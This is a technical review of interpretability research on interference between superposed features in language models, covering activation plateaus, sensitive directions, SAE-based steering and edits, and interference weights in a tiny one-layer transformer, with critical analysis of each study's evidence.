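For λ = 0.09 and q = 0.75, the threshold is 0.42. Doubling the penalty to 0.18 with no crosstalk would give the same value, so we can't tell from the threshold alone how noisy the readouts are. Training several SAEs on the same activations with different penalties would help separate the effects of the penalty and crosstalk, because the part due to the penalty shrinks with λ. Any remaining threshold would still be evidence only about the inputs to the SAE's encoder, which may not resemble the inputs to the model's own neurons.

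### Plateaus around real activations

Perturbation tests don't require knowing which component applies a threshold. The interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) began with toy models in which networks compute new features from overlapping ones. Interference accumulates in these models unless something corrects it. If language models correct interference, small changes to a real activation should have little effect on the output.

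The argument relies on sparsity, with Heimersheim and Mendel assuming that around 100 of some 20,000 features are active in a typical activation. A random change shifts each feature's readout only slightly, so it could leave every inactive feature below its threshold. In GPT-2 small, for example, a change of length 10 shifts the readout along a given unit vector by about 10/√768 = 0.36 if its direction is random, and by 10 if it points along that vector.

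In one experiment, researchers changed the last token's activation in ten-token passages, just before the second of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, which is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. When they rotated a real activation towards a random one, the divergence barely changed for the first 40 degrees. When they started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately.

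The plateau is about as wide as it would need to be to filter out ordinary crosstalk. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical length of 56 for activations at this point in the model. A 40-degree rotation adds a new component of length 56 × sin 40° = 36, which would disturb each readout by about 1.3 if it were spread evenly over the dimensions. By the same estimate, an activation of length 56 causes crosstalk of about 56/√768 = 2.0 in the readouts of absent features. The figure of 2.0 is too high if much of the length comes from a constant component.

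However, the KL divergence can itself create the appearance of a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues observed a step-like curve even when they changed the activation steadily just before the unembedding, where no later layer could filter the change. This is because the divergence grows slowly at first, even when the token scores change steadily. For example, in a model with two possible tokens, if the first token's score starts 5 above the second's and moves steadily to 5 below it, the divergence reaches only 1% of its final value after a quarter of the change and 13% after half.

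Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the original and changed activations after the last layer. In a linear model, this distance would grow in proportion to the change. Real activations still had wider plateaus than random points, so the KL divergence does not explain the whole effect. But the distance rose steadily from the start, so GPT-2 small dampens small changes instead of removing them, as one might expect from smooth activation functions.

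### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts with last-token activations A and B after the first layer, and replaced A with the mixture (1 − t)A + tB for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. They measured how far the final activation moved, as a fraction of its movement at t = 1.

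One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". As the activation moved from the first prompt's to the second's, the output of Qwen2-0.5B changed little at first, jumped partway through, and then changed little again. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two activations lie in different stable regions and that the other two probably share one. But any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, so the "mist" and "dust" activations may simply have started close together.

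Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Normalisation and activation functions cannot produce the jumps by themselves, because they are present before training. Neither OLMo nor Qwen2 has feed-forward biases, so stable regions do not require explicit negative biases. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

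They interpret the regions as semantic distinctions, but some of their results suggest that the regions may simply separate different last tokens. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the smoothest curves consistently shared their last token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, while pairs with sharp jumps had different last tokens. This may be because an activation still represents little more than its token after only one layer.

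Janiak and colleagues also counted the last-layer gates whose input changed sign between the two ends of the mixture. Typically hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates did, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. They infer that a stable region contains many polytopes, the much smaller regions within which no neuron crosses its threshold. But comparing only the two ends does not show where the gates switched, and they could all have switched at the boundary.

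### Normalisation and curvature

A straight line between two activations of equal length passes closer to the origin than either end. If the activations are orthogonal, the midpoint is 29% closer to the origin than the ends, and the direction turns twice as fast there. Normalisation keeps only the direction, so the normalised activation would change faster in the middle even without a filter. Janiak and colleagues argue that such lines mostly stay close to the sphere on which activations lie, but this holds only if the activations already point in similar directions.

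The effect of normalisation is too small to explain the sharpest jumps. For orthogonal activations, one normalisation step raises the steepest slope to about 1.3, compared with 1 for a straight line. The sharpest pairs in Qwen2-0.5B had slopes above 10.

*Activation Plateaus* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, provides further evidence against normalisation as the cause. Its experiments moved between activations in GPT-2 Large along an arc, so that the intermediate activations were not unusually short. The plateaus were almost identical in a variant of the model by Baroni and colleagues that replaces the normalisation steps with linear operations. However, the variant was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so other parts of the model may have taken over a role that normalisation had before.

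The post also traces the plateaus to the feed-forward layers. Fixing the outputs of all these layers at their average over the interpolation eliminated the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs had little effect. Attention had been another plausible cause, because the softmax that sets attention weights pushes the weights of low-scoring tokens towards zero, where small changes in score barely affect them.

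The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. Sharp boundaries therefore don't require a sharp threshold in any single layer. Suppose each layer turns a position t between two activations into 3t² − 2t³, an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1.5 in the middle. A change of 20% shrinks to about 10% after one layer, 3% after two and 0.3% after three. In the middle, the slopes multiply, so the slope after ten layers is about 58.

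Such curvature can arise without overlapping features. A model that continues similar passages in the same way has to be insensitive to small differences between them, even if all its feature directions are orthogonal. *Activation Plateaus* cites work by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, who found that classification networks also magnify differences near the boundaries between classes. Plateaus are therefore consistent with a filter for crosstalk but are weak evidence that models need one.

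The post also counted how many neurons changed sign at each step of the interpolation. For a given distance, the number rose moderately at the boundary, so neurons also switched elsewhere. This supports the claim by Janiak and colleagues that stable regions contain many polytopes (regions within which no neuron crosses its threshold). Within a plateau, the changes from neurons that switch must therefore be small or partly cancel.

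### Sensitive directions

If thresholds act on individual features, a change concentrated on a few features should start to affect the output at a smaller size than a change spread over many. Heimersheim and Mendel's results seemed to confirm this. Moving a real activation towards another real one changed the predictions after a shorter distance than moving it towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

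Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from x towards y produces (1 − t)x + ty, which weakens the features already in x as well as adding those in y. They therefore also tested the direction y₁ − y₂, where neither activation is x, on about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. These directions had less effect than y − x. The difference between real and covariance-matched random directions also almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report, in which he expresses less confidence in its result.

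Both kinds of direction still had more effect than isotropic random ones. Uneven variance can explain this if the model responds most to the directions in which activations vary most. In the earlier example with ten high-variance dimensions out of 768, an isotropic direction has on average only 1.3% of its squared length in those ten, while a covariance-matched one has 40%. A direction can therefore seem unusually important just because more of its length is in high-variance dimensions.

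Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than an isotropic change of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim compared the reconstruction errors with covariance-matched changes instead. The errors' effects were no longer unusually large under this new baseline, although the comparison varied between layers.

They then added the decoder vectors of latents that were not active in the passage. For every SAE they tested, these directions had more effect than isotropic ones, but whether they exceeded the covariance-matched baseline depended on the SAE. The effect was stronger for SAEs that used fewer latents at a time, but no stronger for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end latents are more isotropic, which would make them less effective for the reason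 given above.

These results do not support the prediction that changing one feature should pass a threshold sooner than changing a mixture of many. The prediction could still be true if decoder vectors match the model's features poorly, but the experiment can't distinguish that case from one where the prediction is false.

### Activations assembled from latents

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether activations built from SAE latents behave like real ones. To build each synthetic activation, they took the strengths of the latents active in a real activation and assigned them to other latents. They chose these other latents at random, by matching how often each original latent was active, or by matching both this frequency and the original latent's overlap with the strongest latent. They then moved 1,000 real activations towards each kind of synthetic activation and recorded where the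 final activation changed fastest.

| Target | Length of the change at the steepest point | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Random point with matched covariance | 26.2 | 65% |
| Latents chosen at random | 25.7 | 55% |
| Latents matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Latents matched for frequency and overlap | 21.7 | 56% |

In the middle column, the targets matched for overlap resemble real activations most closely. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is more than an arbitrary "bag" of latents and that the geometric relations between its latents matter. But these targets also lie closer to the starting activation than those matched only for frequency, and the advantage largely disappears in the last column, which corrects for distance. After that correction, even randomly chosen latents resemble real activations slightly more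 than those matched for overlap, by the paper's measure of similarity between distributions, although its text gives the opposite ranking. All the directions are also computed by subtracting the original activation, which is the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

A second experiment started from each kind of activation and moved towards a random one. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Activations matched for frequency and overlap had plateaus no wider than those of random points, and activations matched only for frequency had narrower ones. In a separate check, reconstruction error contributed little to the difference.

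This result is a problem for the idea that models filter each feature independently. Such a filter should protect any sparse combination of features, including one that never occurs in text. The result could mean that SAE latents are not the model's features, or that plateaus depend on which features occur together, as they would if later layers drew activations towards familiar combinations. The synthetic activations did not fully reproduce the overlaps among latents in real activations, so more realistic ones might have wider plateaus.

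Giglemiani and colleagues suggest looking for a level below which a latent does not affect the output. Repeating this test with different numbers of active features, k, would help identify the cause of any such threshold. If the threshold filters out random crosstalk, it should rise roughly as √k, whereas there is no obvious reason for a boundary between two predictions to move this way.

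## Interference observed in trained models

Perturbation tests show that models dampen small artificial changes to their activations, but they don't show whether crosstalk disturbs the models on ordinary text. Researchers have looked for such disturbances in activations, the side effects of edits, and weights. The clearest case comes from the weights of a very small language model.

### The projection of an absent feature

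If feature j is absent from a text, only the crosstalk term of the readout formula remains, so the projection of the activation onto wⱼ is Σ fᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ). With interference, the projection should therefore vary even among texts without the feature. If the strengths of the other features vary independently, the variance of the projection is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the squared overlap of that feature's direction with wⱼ. For random directions, the typical size of the projection is √(k/d), as before. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) suggests that a trained model could have less interference than this by keeping the directions of features it often has to read together closer to orthogonal.

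A spread in the activations' projections onto wⱼ would prove little, because the same calculation applies to every direction in the space, including directions the model never uses. The spread shows only that the activations contain other features. Predicting the projection from an SAE's latents doesn't help either. If the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly and has no constant term, the projection must equal the sum of each latent's strength times its overlap with wⱼ, whatever the latents represent. Comparing the spread along wⱼ with the spread along random directions drawn with the activations' covariance would be more informative. An unusually small spread along wⱼ would suggest that training had reduced interference with the feature.

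A nonzero projection can also have causes other than interference:

- **A correlated feature.** A probe for French that includes part of the direction for male gives a nonzero projection on English text about men.
- **A weakly present feature.** An English review of a Paris restaurant may contain no French, but the model may still represent French weakly because a French word could come next.
- **A badly estimated direction.** The affirmative truth direction of Vicidomini misranked negated sentences because of what the direction itself included, not because an unrelated feature disturbed the readout.

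New texts and balanced groups help rule out the first and last of these causes, as they do for any probe. Weak presence is harder to rule out because the label "absent" describes the text, not what the model represents. Weak presence would tend to make the projections positive, whereas crosstalk from random directions is equally often negative. But crosstalk from features whose overlaps are mostly positive would look the same as weak presence.

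### Crosstalk between active latents

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured a related quantity for latents that are active together. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They define the effective interference between two latents as

(wᵢ · wⱼ) × mean of fᵢfⱼ.

The effective interference between two latents equals their overlap, times how often both are active, times the average product of their strengths when they are. If the strengths are similar, an overlap of 0.5 between latents that are both active on one token in 10,000 gives the same effective interference as an overlap of 0.05 between latents that are both active on one token in 1,000. Latents that are never active together have no effective interference, whatever their overlap. The measure therefore leaves out cases where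 an active latent disturbs the readout of an inactive one, such as Hebrew text disturbing a readout for DNA.

As in the test by Lee and colleagues, these terms sum over all pairs to the mean squared length of the reconstruction minus the mean total squared strength of the latents. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the combined size of the positive and negative terms was about 40–50% of the reconstruction's mean squared length. The positive terms exceeded the negative ones by about 15–25%.

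The combined size is not surprising, since forty random directions of equal strength in 768 dimensions would give about 110%. Unequal strengths would lower this figure. But the positive and negative terms of random directions would nearly cancel, so randomness alone would not explain the surplus of positive terms. The surplus may arise because related latents tend to be active together. It may also arise because the latents together reconstruct the activations' mean, since Costa and Tolooshams's reconstruction formula has no constant term. They call positive terms "constructive" but stress that this describes the length of the reconstruction, not its accuracy or any benefit to the model.

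During training, the squared overlaps across the whole dictionary rose, while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training therefore seems to have separated the latents that are active together without making the whole dictionary more orthogonal, so an average over all decoder overlaps would not show this separation.

Costa and Tolooshams also examined how the encoder handles crosstalk in SAEs that use the same unit vectors for encoding and decoding. They predicted that each latent's bias would equal minus the average crosstalk it receives while active, and the learned biases closely matched this prediction. However, the match follows from algebra whenever the reconstruction error is orthogonal to the decoder vectors of the active latents, so it mainly shows that the error was close to orthogonal. The comparison also concerns active latents, whereas a threshold that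 filters crosstalk matters most for latents that should be inactive.

In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder vectors, each latent's encoder vector was nearly orthogonal to the decoder vectors of other latents that were often and strongly active at the same time. This was true even when the decoder vectors had positive overlaps with each other. These SAEs had learned to read features with little crosstalk, as in the "cat" and "happy" example, though Pythia-160M itself may read them differently.

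### Steering along overlapping directions

Researchers have more control when they edit activations than when they measure them on ordinary text. Adding δwᵢ to an activation changes the readout along wⱼ by δ(wᵢ · wⱼ), while the text and all its other features stay the same. But side effects can occur without overlap, since even orthogonal refusal directions affected each other in later layers. Side effects are therefore evidence of interference only if they grow with the overlap.

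Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested for interference in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 32,768 latents. For each target latent, they chose other latents whose written descriptions had little in common with the target's, but whose directions overlapped with the target's by amounts ranging from below 0.1 to above 0.4. They added the direction of one of these latents to the activation and measured whether the model's predictions moved towards the tokens that most strongly activate the target. The shift grew with the overlap in both models, even after they controlled for the similarity of the descriptions, but it was much smaller in GPT-2 small.

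We should expect some effect from the geometry, because adding a vector of length 10 that has an overlap of 0.4 with the target's direction adds 4 along that direction. The result shows that later layers respond to this component, so their reading vectors do not fully cancel it. It does not show that ordinary crosstalk is strong enough to have the same effect, because Gong and colleagues tuned the strength of each edit, between −20 and 20, to have a clear effect while keeping the output coherent.

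Some of the supposedly unrelated latents may also share a property that their descriptions omit. Gong and colleagues matched each of 3,800 high-overlap pairs of latents with a pair that had much lower overlap but equally similar descriptions. They then asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, which pair was more closely related. It chose the high-overlap pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

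The effects of their other interventions depended less on overlap. In one, they replaced the latent's direction with the gradient of a token that strongly activates it. The effects were about ten times as large but hardly varied with overlap. The target's own gradient was less effective than those of the other latents.

In another test, Gong and colleagues put text that activates an overlapping latent before the prompt and checked whether words of the target's type entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. They tested locations, numbers and science in five models, including three larger ones for which they reused the overlaps from the two small models. Text for latents with high overlaps succeeded more often than text for latents with low overlaps in only 9 of the 15 comparisons. For locations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the success rates were 28.2% with high overlap, 23.1% with low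 overlap and 24.5% with random text. For numbers in Pythia-70M, the corresponding rates were 35.2%, 36.7% and 34.3%. These comparisons only weakly support their conclusion that interference patterns transfer between models.

### Reducing overlap before editing

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, instead reduced the overlaps and tested whether edits became cleaner. Their theory assumes that the model reads each feature linearly along its own direction. Changing feature j by δ then changes the readouts of the other features by a total squared amount of

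δ² Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over every feature i other than j. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the output, which grows with the mean squared overlap.

The Welch bound limits how much an orthogonality penalty can reduce overlap. The experiment used an SAE with 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If the directions were random, each latent's squared overlaps with the others would sum to 28.4 on average, and no arrangement could bring that average below 27.4. The penalty can therefore remove overlap above the random level, but it can barely go below that level unless the SAE uses fewer latents. With the strictest penalty, the SAE used about two thirds as many latents as it did without one.

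Miller and colleagues fine-tuned this SAE on mathematical problems, with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its decoder vectors. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place. They did this with four penalty strengths, including zero. The overlaps fell steadily as the penalty increased, and the models' accuracy on mathematical problems did not change significantly.

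Researchers tested edits using 12 latents that stood for male first names, and wrote each name into 30 word problems. Whenever a name's latent was active, they switched it off and activated the latent for another name, which gave 3,960 edited solutions. The new name appeared in 74.9% of them with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. When the researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still calculated the correct answer.

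The success rate for new names measures only whether an edit works. To measure side effects, Miller and colleagues compared the solutions before and after the edit in two ways. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the original solution's tokens that remain, in the same order, in the edited one. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the distribution of active latents changed. Smaller side effects should raise the recall and lower the divergence. The table gives the mean and 95% confidence interval for each measure.

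| Concept swapped | Penalty | ROUGE-L recall | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | None | 0.763 (0.756–0.771) | 0.222 (0.219–0.225) |
| Names | 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 (0.739–0.750) | 0.254 (0.252–0.257) |
| Names | 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 (0.723–0.735) | 0.235 (0.232–0.239) |
| Names | 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.214 (0.211–0.217) |
| Animals | None | 0.761 (0.741–0.774) | 0.259 (0.248–0.272) |
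| Animals | 10⁻⁴ | 0.819 (0.803–0.835) | 0.246 (0.234–0.259) |
| Locations | None | 0.898 (0.879–0.914) | 0.236 (0.202–0.269) |
| Locations | 10⁻⁴ | 0.894 (0.879–0.905) | 0.182 (0.167–0.198) |

Miller and colleagues describe recall for names as significantly higher under the strictest penalty than without a penalty. The difference is about two standard errors, and the two intervals overlap between 0.766 and 0.771, which does not rule out a real difference. However, the edited solutions all come from the same 30 problems and 12 names, so they are not independent, and the intervals may be too narrow. The divergence for names is more convincing because its intervals do not overlap.

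Among the other concepts, recall clearly improved for animals, but the intervals for divergence overlap. For locations, divergence fell and recall hardly changed. The paper's text attributes the gain in recall to locations, but its figures show the gain for animals. The strictest penalty also raised the share of correct answers after animal swaps from 62.8% to 72.5%, but did not significantly change the share for names.

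For names, both measures were worse with the two weaker penalties than with none. If overlap were the main cause of side effects, these intermediate penalties should have given intermediate results. The success rate for new names rose steadily with the penalty, both in this experiment and in a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that low overlap makes a new concept easier to insert than that it reduces damage to other features. Other changes, such as the smaller number of latents in use, could partly explain even the higher success rate.

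### Interference weights in toy models

Researchers examine a model's virtual weights to find harm that its own connections cause on ordinary text. Olah and colleagues showed in toy models how harmful virtual weights can arise. They reinterpreted the ReLU autoencoder as a network whose task is to copy each feature from its input to its output. The virtual weight from feature i to feature j is wᵢ · wⱼ. Only the weight from a feature to itself helps with this task, and the weights between different features arise because the features share dimensions.

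In one experiment, two autoencoders were trained from different starting values to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. The weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, as one would expect if they had no function.

In this model, most real weights are also larger than the interference weights. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder one, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the network has to combine features instead of copying them. The real and interference weights then overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. The researchers had seen signs of the same problem in an earlier one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

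Their note also discusses a definition of interference that does not depend on loss. Under this definition, interference is each virtual weight minus the ideal weight that the network would learn if it had enough dimensions. If the ideal weight is 1 and the learned weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2. Under the definition based on loss, the whole learned weight is real if deleting it makes predictions worse.

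### Unused weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A simpler check in a large model is whether the features that a virtual weight connects are ever active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that in earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. The earlier researchers suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

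The observation shows that a map of the weights includes many connections that go unused on ordinary text, but not that all of them are useless. A strongly negative weight can keep its target feature inactive whenever its source feature is active. In that case, the weight is the reason the two features are never active together. Distinguishing such weights from useless ones requires deleting them and observing what changes.

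### A language model small enough to take apart

Turner and colleagues studied interference in a one-layer transformer that they trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, a feed-forward layer of 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no biases or normalisation, so every direct path through it is a fixed product of matrices, and its virtual weights are the same in every context.

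A transcoder with 4,096 latents replaced the feed-forward neurons. A transcoder is a network similar to an SAE, but it predicts the layer's output from its input. Its prediction is imperfect, so the expanded model adds the remaining error back as a separate term, which makes its output the same as the original model's.

The expanded model has a separate weight for every connection between its inputs, latents and output scores. It has 5,120 inputs, one for each of the 4,096 tokens and each of the 1,024 positions in the text.

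| Connection | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inputs to token scores | 21.0 |
| Inputs to latents | 21.0 |
| Latents to token scores | 16.8 |
| Inputs to token scores, through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Inputs to latents, through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores, in four heads | 104.9 |

The model's 2.9 million weights expand to about 331 million virtual weights, which cannot vary independently. For example, the 21 million direct weights from inputs to token scores depend on only 2.1 million learned numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices. If training changes a token's vector to improve one prediction, it also changes that token's connections to all 4,096 scores.

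### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure how much each virtual weight affects the predictions and whether it improves them. They call the size of the effect the weight's effectiveness. Let a be the list of changes that a weight makes to the token scores, and let p be the model's probabilities for the tokens. Then

effectiveness = ½ × mean of Varₚ(a),

where Varₚ(a) is the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. A weight that raised all scores equally would have an effectiveness of zero.

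If a weight w affects the score of a single token, and its source is active with strength s, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² × mean of s²p(1 − p),

where p is now that token's probability. Suppose s = 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 0.0002 each time its source is active. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.08, or 400 times as much, although the weight is only half as large.

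Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when one deletes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. For a weight to a single token, the change in loss at one position is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token is correct,

and only the logarithm if it is not. In the example, suppose the token with a probability of 0.2 is correct 20% of the time. Deleting its weight raises the loss by about 0.065 nats on average (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). If the token with a probability of 0.0001 is never correct, deleting its weight lowers the loss by about 0.00009 nats.

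Many weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to estimate whether they help or hurt on average. Turner and colleagues calculated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful on average, because any probability it gives "utions" comes from tokens that could be correct.

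The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm because other paths through the model keep the probability of "utions" low. If they reduced it to one in a million, for example, a weight of 2 would raise it only to about seven in a million. The final softmax therefore suppresses interference much as a threshold would. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list, with "T" first and "E" second.

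The model probably did not learn this connection for its own sake. Turner and colleagues argue that there would be no reason for the weight to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, but the harm is measured directly and does not depend on the transcoder. The example therefore links a specific connection in a trained language model to higher loss.

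However, the connection between "IN" and "utions" may have a cause other than chance overlap between unrelated features. The vector for "IN" may include a property shared by many word fragments that are likely to be followed by endings such as "utions". The weight could then be a side effect of a useful generalisation that applies regardless of capitalisation. It would still be an interference weight under the loss-based definition, which applies whatever the cause. Incomplete training may also contribute, since the loss was still falling when training stopped.

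The size of a weight does not reliably show whether it is useful. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights raise the scores of pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful. But for a latent that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights lead to Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful.

### A feature held back by negative weights

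Another latent is active on newlines in code, mostly within lists of similar declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the newline token is small. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would conclude that the latent detects position.

The position weights matter little. Positions affect the latent both directly and through attention, and these effects almost cancel. Together they never supply more than about 30% of the input that the latent needs to become active. The decisive positive input comes through attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate code. But other whitespace tokens receive about as much of this input as newlines do, so attention alone cannot explain why the latent responds more strongly to newlines.

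The latent stays inactive on whitespace tokens other than newlines because its strongest negative weights come from those tokens. Suppose the latent activates when its input reaches 1, and attention supplies 1.5. A newline that adds 0.1 brings the total to 1.6 and the latent activates, while another whitespace token that adds −1.2 brings the total to 0.3 and the latent stays inactive.

Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effect by recalculating the latent's activity without it. In the example, removing the weight of −1.2 would raise the input from 0.3 to 1.5 and make the latent active. A measure that considered only active latents would assign this weight no effect. By Turner and colleagues' measure, the negative whitespace weights are among the most effective and helpful weights into the latent. Deleting them because their source and target are rarely active together would remove part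 of the mechanism.

### How much of the model is interference

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing 70% of the weights erases about 0.2% of this improvement, and removing 85% erases about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first gave worse results at every level. Performance fell substantially when only 1% of the weights remained, about as many as in the original model.

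Most virtual weights are therefore nearly irrelevant, but the removed weights were not harmful as a group, since removing them did not lower the loss. Turner and colleagues also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

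In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% had negative mean helpfulness. Many of the positive and negative values were too small to distinguish from zero, so the number of weights with each sign indicates little about how much harm interference does. The sizes of the effects are more informative. The helpful effects in the sample added up to 13 times as much as the harmful ones.

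Scaling this sample up to all 331 million weights gives about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. These totals are very rough, because a few large weights dominate them and the effects of separate deletions do not simply add up. For example, the difference between the totals is 5.6 nats, but the model's actual gain over guessing is 4.9. The totals still suggest that the harm is much smaller than the help, but not negligible. Training may not have been able to avoid this harm, because the matrices that produce the harmful weights also produce the helpful ones.

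### Limits of the tiny model

The model is much simpler than current language models. In a model with many layers, a virtual weight's effect on the output also depends on what later layers do with it. Normalisation rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the text, so the strength of a virtual connection would no longer be fixed. Turner and colleagues say that their measures do not scale well to the largest models. They also point out that deleting one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. One therefore could not simply remove the harm they measured from the model.

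The transcoder is another source of uncertainty. Some of its latents respond to several unrelated properties, so a weight that seems harmful could combine a helpful connection with a harmful one. Turner and colleagues did not score the effectiveness or helpfulness of the error term that corrects for the transcoder's mistakes. These problems affect the newline latent but not the direct weight from "IN" to "utions".

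Even for direct connections between tokens, the number of interference weights depends on the units a researcher chooses. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness in the random sample would take only 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times as many as in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that many of these weights are parts of more general rules. A rule that a group of 50 word endings precedes a group of 100 word beginnings needs one weight if the model has a feature for each group, but 5,000 if every token is a separate unit. Some of those 5,000 weights could be harmful even though the rule as a whole is helpful.
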